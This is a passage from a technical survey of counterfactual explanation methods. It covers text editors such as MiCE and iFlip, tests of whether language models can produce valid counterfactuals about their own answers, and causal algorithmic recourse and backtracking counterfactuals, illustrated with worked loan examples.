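To create a known shortcut, Bender and Morik trained the blond-hair classifiers on portraits in which gender matched the label 98% of the time, with men in the "not blond" class. They then generated counterfactuals and checked whether each edit had changed the hair. If it had changed only other features, such as those associated with gender, they added the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrained the classifier.

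The test set was 1,000 portraits, balanced so that gender did not help predict hair colour. Average accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour rose from 74.3% to 78.3% for the conventional network, and from 55.0% to 72.3% for the classifier that used CLIP's codes. The best of four other correction methods reached 77.5% on the conventional network, so counterfactuals gave only a slight advantage there.

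## Counterfactual text and language models' own counterfactuals

Gradient descent can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but it has no small steps to take from one text to another, because each word is either replaced or left alone. Trying every edit is also impractical. If each word of a 230-word film review can be replaced with any of 10,000 others, there are 2.3 million possible one-word edits and about 2.6 trillion two-word edits, most of which don't produce sensible English.

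### Masking words and refilling them

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, split the search into two problems, where to edit and what to write there. They used the gradient of the explained classifier to find the words that affect its output most, and a second model, the editor, to replace them. The editor was T5, a language model already trained to restore missing stretches of text. They trained it further on texts with the most influential words hidden and the label written in front, so that it learned which words go with which label.

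To explain a prediction, MiCE then works as follows:

1. Rank the words of the text by the size of the classifier's gradient.
2. Mask a share of the top-ranked words, up to 55% of the text.
3. Write the target label in front, and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
4. Run the classifier on all 15 versions. If one of them gets the target label, try masking fewer words. If none does, mask more.
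5. If four such attempts produce no flip, start another round from the three most promising versions, for at most three rounds.

MiCE flipped the classifier's answer on all 5,000 film reviews in the test, changing 17% of the words on average. It flipped the answer on 99.2% of newsgroup posts by changing an average of 26% of the words, and on 91.5% of reading-comprehension questions by changing 33%. When Ross and colleagues skipped the editor's extra training, MiCE still flipped the answer on 99.5% of the reviews, but the average edit grew to 36% of the words. A search that tries so many versions will nearly always find one that flips the answer, so the size of the edit is a better measure of the editor's quality than the flip rate.

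In a review that praised a war film's acting and characters, MiCE changed the final rating from "7/10" to "4/10". The classifier's prediction went from positive to negative, although all the praise remained. Ross and colleagues then examined the 902 reviews whose predictions MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. Ratings were among the words that MiCE removed or inserted far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier appears to have learned to use ratings as a shortcut, much as the smile classifier used reddened cheeks.

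People edit reviews differently from MiCE. The researchers compared MiCE's edits of 76 reviews with those of human editors who had rewritten the same reviews to reverse the opinion. The human edits were about as small as MiCE's (15% of the words against 18%), but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people changed. The human editors were trying to change what the review meant, whereas MiCE only has to change the classifier's answer, so the low overlap is not a defect.

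Unlike Martens and Provost's deletion sets, MiCE's edits can include unnecessary changes. MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds for an average film review. Each round after the first runs the editor and the classifier 180 times each.

Wu and others built Polyjuice (2021) by further training GPT-2, an early language model, on existing collections of sentences and their counterfactual versions. The user chooses a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and can mark the words to replace. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the model being explained plays no part in the writing and is used only to select the candidates that change its prediction most. Polyjuice therefore needs no gradients, but nothing directs it to the words that matter to a particular classifier. It also needs correct counterfactuals to learn from, and *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that these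 do not exist for every classification task. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's sentences contained leftover blank markers, which had to be deleted.

### A large language model as the editor

A large language model can edit a text from a written instruction, without gradients or special training. The simplest method, FIZLE, gives the model the text and asks for a minimal edit that would change the label. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) measured how often this works when the explained model is a BERT classifier, a much smaller language model trained for one task. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the editor, a single attempt changed the classifier's label for 92% of film reviews but only 42% of news articles. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it changed the label for 16% of news articles.

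Their own method, iFlip, adds a loop. The editor proposes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label is still wrong, the editor receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that an attribution method scores as important, or the editor's own written criticism. These are the flip rates with the smallest editor, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2:

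| Task | One attempt (FIZLE) | Loop without feedback | Loop with written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| News topics | 30.8% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Inference, editing the premise | 30.5% | 50.8% | 63.8% |
| Inference, editing the hypothesis | 40.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. FIZLE uses its own prompt, so retrying doesn't explain all of the difference between the first two columns. Checking and retrying still appear to account for most of the improvement, and the criticism clearly helps in only one row.

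Wang and colleagues' ablation gives little support to their claim that pointing the editor to important words is one of three paramount components. With randomly chosen words, the editor flipped the prediction on 79.4% of news articles and 67.2% of premises, compared with 80.2% and 58.7% with words chosen by SHAP, a standard attribution method. Pointing to the most important words rather than the least important ones produced about 1% more flips with 11% fewer edits. The evidence for stopping at the first success is better, because later rounds sometimes overturned edits that had already worked when the loop continued.

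These failure rates are the practical reason for running the explained model on every edit. An editor writes what would usually change the label, but the explained model may depend on something else. If an editor turned the praise for the war film into complaints but left "7/10" in place, Ross and colleagues' classifier might still classify the review as positive. Another language model cannot replace the explained one in this check. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found that the measured flip rate depends on which model judges the edited texts, and even the best judge differed from human raters by 22.78% on average. Running the explained model shows whether its answer changed, but on this evidence human readers are still needed to judge whether the meaning of the text changed.

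An edit can pass the re-test and still be a poor explanation. The editor is a second model with its own tendencies, like the autoencoder in REVISE. If it rewrites a whole review, the classifier's prediction will probably flip, but the developer will not learn which changes mattered.

### Asking a model about its own answer

When the model being explained is a large language model, a user can ask it directly what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. Asked what would have changed the rating to low risk, it answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have. This answer is a self-generated counterfactual. It may be false, because the model can write it without making a prediction for the changed input.

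Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced a test for such replies in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which gives the edited input to the same model and checks whether its answer changes. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The re-test needs a new conversation, because the first answer can otherwise bias the second. One re-test may not be enough, because a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. If an edited input gets the target answer in 60% of runs, a single re-test could pass or fail it, and the share of successful runs is more informative than either result.

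Nobody can list every possible edit to free text, so re-testing the model on an edited text can establish that a counterfactual is valid, but not whether a smaller change would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which Mayne and others published in September 2025, avoids this problem by using three small tabular tasks written out as sentences. The tasks ask whether a person's income is above $50,000, given their age and education; whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task has between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers collected a model's answer to each input in a separate conversation, so they could look up whether a given counterfactual was valid and which valid one was nearest.

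They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first had to revise the input so that its own answer would be the opposite. In a second condition, it had to make the smallest such revision, and the prompt explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The overshoot in the table is how much further the model's counterfactual was from the original than the nearest valid one was, as a fraction of the span of the data.

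| Task | o3, any revision: valid | Overshoot | o3, smallest revision: valid | Overshoot | Average validity of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 | 97% → 36% |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 | 96% → 20% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 | 98% → 27% |

The perfect validity in the first condition is easy to achieve. When o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

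In the second condition, most revisions were too small to change the answer. The low overshoot in that condition is partly a selection effect, because overshoot is measured only on valid counterfactuals, and a small revision is valid only if the original was already close to the boundary. The models found the exact nearest counterfactual in 14.9% of cases on average, up from 2.9% in the first condition, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Falling short is more harmful than overshooting for someone who plans to act on the explanation, because an applicant who raises her income to the stated figure will be refused again.

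### Why the models miss

The researchers considered three explanations for the failures. The first is that the models have no stable boundary to find. To test this, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways and put each version to Llama 3.3 70B with random sampling. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Instability therefore accounts for few of the failures for this model and task.

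Some of the models may have failed the main task partly because they are poor at calculating the distance. In 1,000 trials, each model had to pick the nearest of four houses to a given one, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 scored between 58% and 72%. But o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models at least 98% of the time, and they failed the main task too.

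That leaves self-prediction, the model's ability to predict its own answer to a different input. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before its answers about houses. In them, the model compared distances correctly but reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general, and never considered whether its own answer would change. The researchers then gave it a six-step procedure for proposing a revision, predicting how it would answer in a new conversation, adjusting the revision and repeating. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and overshoot rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

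This third explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against the other two. It comes from one model on one task, and the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation. They leave open whether language models could learn to do so.

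### Larger models and longer texts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reports more favourable results. The study tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a film review as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. It then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its label, and labelled the edited text.

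| Model | Film reviews flipped | Inference examples flipped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3% | 22% |
| LLaMA 8B | 80% | 65% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 study found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. Model size helps reconcile these results, since most of the improvement in the table comes below 32 billion parameters, and the smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion.

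The gap in validity is harder to explain. When asked for a minimal edit, large models flipped the prediction for most texts but for few tabular inputs. One likely reason is that an edit to a text can be much larger than necessary without anyone being able to prove it. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience is edited to call it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit changes every opinion in the sentence, though one or two changes might have been enough. The researchers measure how much of the original text survives, but say this does not establish that an edit is the smallest possible.

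Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. For film reviews, this share rose from 33% in the smallest LLaMA model to 50% in the largest, and from 30% to 59% in the Qwen family. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. The result is weak evidence, because a model may rely on something no annotator would mark. For example, if a model based its decision on the rating at the end of a review, editing that rating would be faithful to the decision but could lower the share.

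Changing the prompt had mixed effects. In one variant, the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then edited only those. These edits matched the human annotations best in 15 of 20 settings. The researchers conclude that this variant made the explanations less faithful, but in their results it raised the flip rate in 11 of the 20 settings. It lowered the flip rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Keeping the original question and answer in the conversation while the model wrote its edit gave the highest flip rate in 12 settings.

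### Newer models and special training

Both studies used models that were no longer at the frontier in 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it tested the models' explanations of their answers rather than their ability to write counterfactuals. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a real case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without.

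The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

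Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

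These results are consistent with those of September 2025. An explanation can correctly identify age as a factor, and so help someone predict the next answer, without giving the age at which the answer would have changed. This test does not show whether the models of early 2026 could find that age.

Training may help language models predict their own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, to predict how their answers would change if part of the input were removed. In one task, that part was a hint such as "Hint: A" attached to a multiple-choice question. The correct explanations used in training came from each model's behaviour before training, and a penalty discouraged its ordinary answers from changing during training.

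The answers drifted a little anyway, so the old explanations were sometimes wrong about the new model. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that could depend on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. If the model had only memorised its training examples, its explanations would have matched its old behaviour instead. Without the penalty, they did match the old behaviour better.

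Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another with the same hint. Copied values that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the trained model uses some of the same internal computation to answer and to explain. But the task is easier than writing a counterfactual, because the model is told which part of the input to remove and does not have to search for the smallest change that would reverse its answer.

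## Why a flipped prediction is not yet a causal claim

Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "With a bank balance of $30,000, you would have got the loan." She could take this as an answer to any of three questions:

- Would the model's output change if the balance in her file changed?
- If she changes her balance in real life, what happens to her other features?
- Would the change alter the real outcome that the model predicts, such as whether she repays the loan?

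A standard counterfactual explanation shows only that the model gives the target output for a changed input. This is true by construction, because the search keeps only inputs that get that output. Plausibility constraints don't make the explanation causal, because at most they show that people with the new profile exist.

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, stress the difference between a prediction and the real outcome. A prediction is always an effect of the input, because the model calculates it from the input. The real outcome may be a cause of the input, or share a cause with it. If a model detects flu from a patient's temperature, a drug that lowers the temperature changes the prediction without curing the flu. Improving the real outcome matters most once people act on explanations. But a person who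 follows the advice may not even get the new prediction, because changing one feature can change others.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) traces this problem to two unstated steps in earlier work. Researchers had treated a statement about what would have had to be different in the past as a statement about what should be different in the future, and then as a recommendation about what to do. The paper uses causal models to determine when those steps are justified.

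### Infer, intervene, recompute

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. Karimi and colleagues give an example with two features:

salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₁ stands for everything outside the model that determines a person's salary, and U₂ for everything except salary that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or a high rent. The causal graph for these equations has one arrow, from salary to balance. Balance is therefore a descendant of salary, meaning that salary influences it directly or through other variables.

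An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a relative's gift sets the balance to $30,000, the second equation becomes "balance = 30,000", and the salary stays the same. Observing that someone has $30,000 is different, because it also gives information about their salary. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulate, people with that balance earn about $100,000 on average, because higher earners save more.

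The lender in their example approves an application if salary + 5 × balance is at least 225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her total is 200,000. Changing one feature at a time gives two counterfactual explanations, a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. To find out what a raise would really do for her, the causal model needs three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from her file. Her balance is $25,000 and 30% of her salary is $22,500, so U₂ is $2,500.
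2. Intervene by setting her salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same U₂. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough. That is a raise of 13.3% (the paper gives 14%), compared with 33% in the feature-wise explanation. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and 1.5 through savings, so a $10,000 raise closes a gap of 25,000. A salary of $100,000 would also get her the loan, with a total of 262,500, but it is $15,000 a year more than she needs.

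Inferring U₂ makes the answer specific to her. People who earn $85,000 have an average balance of $25,500, which gives a total of only 212,500, so a lender that predicted her new balance from the average would wrongly conclude that $85,000 was too little. Her balance would be higher than that because she already has $2,500 more than the average for her current salary, and the calculation assumes that she would stay $2,500 above average.

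The equations also leave out time. If she gets her raise on Monday and reapplies on Tuesday, her balance is still $25,000, her total is 210,000 and the lender refuses her again. She would need a year at the new salary to save the extra $3,000, so the advice to earn $85,000 should include a waiting period.

### When feature-wise advice fails outright

In the loan example, ignoring the causal link only makes the advice too demanding. Karimi and colleagues describe a case where the advice can fail completely. A farming team wants a higher rice yield and can choose where to put its paddy. A model predicts the yield from altitude, temperature and other conditions, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher site. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the colder air may cancel the benefit.

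For example, suppose the model predicts a high yield if altitude in hundreds of metres plus temperature in °C is at least 30. A paddy at 300 metres and 25°C scores 3 + 25 = 28. The feature-wise counterfactual is 500 metres at 25°C, which scores 30. But temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so when the team moves to 500 metres, it drops to 23°C and the score is still 28. No altitude would raise the score, although the counterfactual was valid as a statement about the model.

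Suppose a person makes exactly the feature changes that a counterfactual explanation recommends. Karimi and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that, in general, she ends up with the profile in the explanation, and is therefore guaranteed the new decision, if and only if the changed features have no causal descendants among the remaining features.

The proof compares her new profile with the promised one, feature by feature. The features she acts on match because she set them. Features that are not downstream of her actions keep their old values, as the explanation assumed. If there are no other features, the two profiles are identical, so the model approves her new one. If another feature is downstream of her actions, its causes have changed, so its value generally changes too, and she ends up with a profile that the search never checked. The words "in general" exclude rare cases in which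 the downstream feature does not respond, for example because its equation is flat over the relevant range.

In the loan example, balance has no descendants, so "balance $30,000" is safe advice. Salary affects balance, so "salary $100,000" is not guaranteed to work. It still works here because the unplanned change in her balance helps her. The proposition identifies advice that could fail, and whether it does depends on the direction and size of the downstream effects.

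A person could restore the guarantee by holding every descendant at its old value. The farmers could build a climate-controlled greenhouse at 500 metres and keep it at 25°C. The applicant could earn $100,000 and spend the extra $7,500 she would normally have saved, which would keep her balance at $25,000 and her total at exactly 225,000, though she would have no reason to. Holding a variable still takes effort, but ordinary distance functions add nothing for it because the variable doesn't change.

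Every feature-wise explanation is safe to use as advice only if no feature influences another. Karimi and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for a typical model. They suggest calling the results of existing methods "contrastive" explanations, since the searches involve no causal reasoning.

### Searching for actions instead of profiles

Instead of the nearest profile with the target output, Karimi and colleagues' minimal-intervention problem looks for the cheapest set of actions A that leads to one:

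minimise cost(A), subject to f(x_A) = the target output

where x_A is the profile that results when the person with factual input x carries out A, calculated by the three steps above. As in earlier methods, the user can also restrict the search to feasible actions and plausible results.

If each unobserved factor is an added term, as U₂ is, the calculation needs no separate inference step. A feature that the person acts on takes its chosen value, and any other feature takes its old value plus the change caused by the new values of its causes. The applicant's balance becomes $25,000 + 0.3 × ($85,000 − $75,000) = $28,000. Because this formula is explicit, existing search programs can use it in place of the unchanged features. Karimi and colleagues built their version on MACE, the satisfiability-based method.

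They measured the effort an action takes by dividing each deliberate change by that feature's range. On this measure, raising the applicant's salary by $10,000 takes about half as much effort as raising her balance by $5,000. The raise produces a profile that looks further from her file because her balance also grows as a result, but only the change in salary counts as effort.

The least-effort intervention never requires more effort than a feature-wise recommendation that is feasible and works. Karimi and colleagues prove this as Proposition 4.1, but it follows almost immediately from the definition, because the search also considers that recommendation. Their experiment therefore shows only how much the effort can be reduced. It used the German Credit dataset and a graph in which gender and age influence the amount borrowed, which in turn influences the repayment period. For one 32-year-old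 man whom the model rated a risk, the feature-wise recommendation was to wait until he was 38. The least-effort intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This required 42% less effort than the feature-wise recommendation.

For 50 applicants, the feature-wise recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the interventions when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody carried out any of these actions. Karimi and colleagues calculated the results of every action from causal equations, which they estimated by fitting straight lines to the same data. The comparison is therefore informative only if the assumed graph and the fitted lines are right.

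### What counts as an action

The calculation also depends on whether an action replaces a variable's usual causes or adds to them. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500. If the program treats the gift as an ordinary intervention that sets her balance to $27,500, it cuts the link from salary to savings. Her total is then 80,000 + 5 × 27,500 = 217,500, and the program wrongly predicts that she won't get the loan. But she still saves 30% of her salary, so the raise adds $1,500 to her balance and the gift adds $2,500. This brings her balance to $29,000 and her total to 225,000.

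Karimi and colleagues call the second kind of action an additive intervention. An insulin injection is additive because the body continues to regulate its own insulin, while a greenhouse replaces the effect of altitude on temperature. The equations don't determine which type applies, so someone who understands the variables has to decide before the search begins.

A causal model also changes what it means to freeze a feature. Earlier methods stopped the search from altering any feature a person could not directly control. But an applicant who can't edit her credit score can still raise it by saving more. Karimi and colleagues forbid direct action on such a feature but let its value change as a result of other actions. For a feature that must not change at all, such as race, they also forbid action on anything the causal model treats as its cause.

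Mahajan, Tan and Sharma had made an earlier attempt to add causality in 2019, by penalising counterfactuals whose values differed from those the causal equations would produce. Karimi and colleagues object that deliberate actions often cause such differences. For instance, a gift leaves the applicant with more money than her salary and habits would predict. The penalty would therefore push the search towards features that have no causes in the model, and people often can't change these features, such as age and birthplace.

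### With only part of the causal model

The primary limitation of their approach, according to Karimi and colleagues, is that hardly anyone knows the true equations. Their calculation assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. If wealthy families both help people into well-paid jobs and give them money, salary and balance will rise together in the data even where salary has little effect on saving. Suppose a lender estimates from such data that balances rise by 30 cents per dollar of salary, when a raise adds only 10 cents. At a salary of $85,000, the applicant would have a balance of $26,000 and a total of 215,000, and the lender would refuse her.

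*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), by Karimi, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and Valera, takes a probabilistic approach to recourse when causal knowledge is incomplete. In the loan example, suppose savings rates of 20%, 30% and 40% are equally likely. The applicant would need to earn $87,500, $85,000 or about $83,300, respectively. Advice to earn $85,000 therefore has a two-in-three chance of working, while advice to earn $87,500 works at all three rates. The lender can make its advice more reliable by recommending a higher salary, but the calculated probability may be wrong if the assumed savings rates are wrong.

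Some advice remains safe with less knowledge. In the example, each further piece of causal knowledge lets the lender promise approval at a lower salary:

| What the lender knows | Advice that is certain to work |
|---|---|
| Salary may affect balance, but balance does not affect salary | Balance of $30,000 |
| Also, this applicant's balance will not fall if her salary rises | Salary of $100,000 |
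| Also, each extra dollar of salary adds 20 to 40 cents to her balance | Salary of $87,500 |
| Each extra dollar of salary adds exactly 30 cents to her balance | Salary of $85,000 |

More data can't always fill the gaps. Suppose there is a second world in which people with above-average savings for a salary below $80,000 would have below-average savings, by the same amount, for a higher salary, and vice versa. If U₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, this world has the same spread of balances at every salary as the original one. We can't tell the two worlds apart using data that record each person once, even if an experimenter assigns the salaries at random. But in the second world, the applicant's balance at a salary of $85,000 would be 25,500 − 2,500 = $23,000, and her total would still be 200,000.

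The second world is strange, and we can rule it out by assuming that U₂ is additive. That assumption is about how the same person would fare under two different salaries, so neither a large dataset nor a correct causal graph is enough to confirm it. Without the equations, a lender can estimate how a raise affects people like her on average, but can't guarantee the result for her.

### Changing the starting conditions instead

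An intervention is only one way to imagine that something had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) begins with a dilemma about deterministic worlds, in which the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix everything that happens. If an event had been different, either a law would have been broken or the starting conditions would have been different. Lewis chose the first option and imagined a small miracle that brings the event about. Interventions express this option in equations. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps the causal laws and changes the unobserved starting conditions.

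A standard example about a firing squad shows the difference between the interventional and backtracking readings. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. On the interventional reading, something such as a jammed rifle stops him, but the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, the riflemen always obey the captain and the captain always obeys the court, so if the first rifleman did not shoot, there was no court order and no signal. The second rifleman therefore did not shoot either, and the prisoner is alive.

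People use both readings. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the imagined event, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. This fits how explanations are used, since an applicant who wants advice is asking about effects, while a developer diagnosing a decision is often asking about causes.

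In the loan example, the question "What if her balance had been $30,000?" has one interventional answer. The extra money comes from outside, so her salary stays at $75,000 and her total is 225,000. Backtracking allows many answers, because her salary, U₂, or both could have been different. If only U₂ differed, it was $7,500 instead of $2,500, and the result matches the intervention. If only her salary differed, she earned about $91,700. Any combination of the two changes that produces $30,000 also fits the equations.

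To choose among these worlds, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduce a backtracking conditional, P_B(U* | U), which gives the probability of each alternative set of unobserved factors U* given the actual set U. One natural choice makes U* less probable the further it is from U, which still requires choosing a distance, now between sets of unobserved factors. The explanation for a decision is then the most probable input given the other output.

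For the question "What if the loan had been approved?", the possible readings give these results:

| Reading | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Change only the salary in the file | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Raise her salary and let her savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 |
| Backtrack, dividing changes in U₁ and U₂ by their standard deviations | $84,756 | $28,049 |
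| Backtrack, measuring changes in U₁ and U₂ in dollars | $77,000 | $29,600 |

All five profiles reach the threshold. The backtracking rows use squared distances and the spread of the simulated population, where the standard deviation is about $31,600 for U₁ and $2,500 for U₂. A $10,000 difference in salary is therefore ordinary, while a $5,000 difference in U₂ is two standard deviations, so with scaling nearly all of the change is in salary. Without scaling, most of the change is in U₂, because each extra dollar of U₂ raises the total by 5, compared with 2.5 for a dollar of salary.

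A backtracking result is a poor guide to what an applicant should change. If she raised her salary to $84,756, as in the fourth row, her balance would become about $27,927 and the lender would still refuse her, by 610 points. The result in that row also depends on U₂ being about $122 higher, and the explanation doesn't show how to change U₂. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that interventions are the right tool for recourse. They suggest backtracking as a promising direction for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision, but they ran no tests with users.

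Backtracking counterfactuals may require less causal knowledge. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show in Proposition 8 that two models give the same answer to every backtracking counterfactual if their equations always produce the same observed values from the same unobserved factors, even if their arrows point in opposite directions. Suppose one unobserved factor U fixes two features that are always equal. The backtracking answers are the same whether the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, or U causes each separately. These answers are therefore easier to obtain, but they don't show which feature a person should act on.

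### Backtracking with neural networks

Working with a full probability distribution over alternative worlds is slow, and for images exact computation is usually impossible. DeepBC, a method from Kladny and colleagues, trains a separate generative network for each causal equation. It converts the factual input into its unobserved factors, searches for the smallest change to those factors that produces the requested outcome, and passes the changed factors back through the networks. If the only variables are an image and a classifier's output, this becomes a search through latent codes, much like REVISE. With several variables, the latent codes are structured according to the causal graph.

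DeepBC was tested on images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. When the request was for a brighter digit, backtracking also made the strokes thicker, so the image resembled the training data. An intervention on brightness left the strokes unchanged and produced bright, thin digits, which were rare in the data. When the request was for thicker strokes, the two methods agreed, because thickness has no causes in the graph for backtracking to change.

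DeepBC still depends on the causal graph. When the researchers trained it with the arrow reversed, its counterfactuals for thicker strokes varied with the chosen distance, but with the correct arrow they did not. This doesn't contradict Proposition 8, because the proposition compares models with the same unobserved factors, and networks trained on different graphs learn different factors from the same data. Like the interventional method, DeepBC also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

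Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that DeepBC can return an input far from the original, because it measures distance only between unobserved factors. Their method, BRACE, measures both:

minimise d_X(x, x′) + λ · d_U(u, u′), subject to f(x′) = the target output

Here u and u′ are the unobserved factors behind the factual input x and the counterfactual x′. With λ = 0, this is the 2017 search with its target made a strict condition. As λ grows, the result approaches that of DeepBC. In the loan example, a small λ gives a profile like the one in the first row of the table, and a very large λ gives a profile like one in a backtracking row.

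Fatemi and colleagues prove that if the causal equations are invertible, so that each input corresponds to exactly one set of unobserved factors, then backtracking can also produce the result of any intervention. For instance, the gift that brings the applicant's balance to $30,000 gives the same profile as a world where U₂ was $7,500. This means BRACE can run a single search over the factors, whereas a search over interventions may have to consider every subset of features, which is more than a million for 20 features.

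They also claim a theorem in which BRACE "outperforms" Karimi and colleagues' method under certain conditions, including linear equations and a linear model. The comparison measures how far the final profile is from the original, so it counts every downstream change against a recommendation. In the loan example, the $3,000 that the applicant saves automatically would count against the advice to seek a raise. Karimi and colleagues' method doesn't count it, because she does nothing extra to save it. The theorem therefore favours BRACE as a way to find similar profiles, but it doesn't show that BRACE finds easier actions.

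The experiment has a similar weakness. Fatemi and colleagues took a 24-year-old woman from the German Credit data who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months and whom the model rated high-risk:

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $89.75 |
| 2017 search | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
| Minimal intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.3 |
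| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $123.8 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112.2 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76.4 |

The 2017 search and the minimal intervention agree because the repayment period has no descendants, which is the safe case in Proposition 3.1. But Karimi and colleagues ruled out direct action on the repayment period in their own experiment, so they solved a different problem. Fatemi and colleagues prefer BRACE because, they argue, an explanation is less actionable the more it changes the monthly repayment. They don't report the repayment for DeepBC, but the values in its row put it 15% below the original, a smaller change than BRACE's 25% increase. DeepBC's real disadvantages here are that she would have to wait three years and borrow much less.

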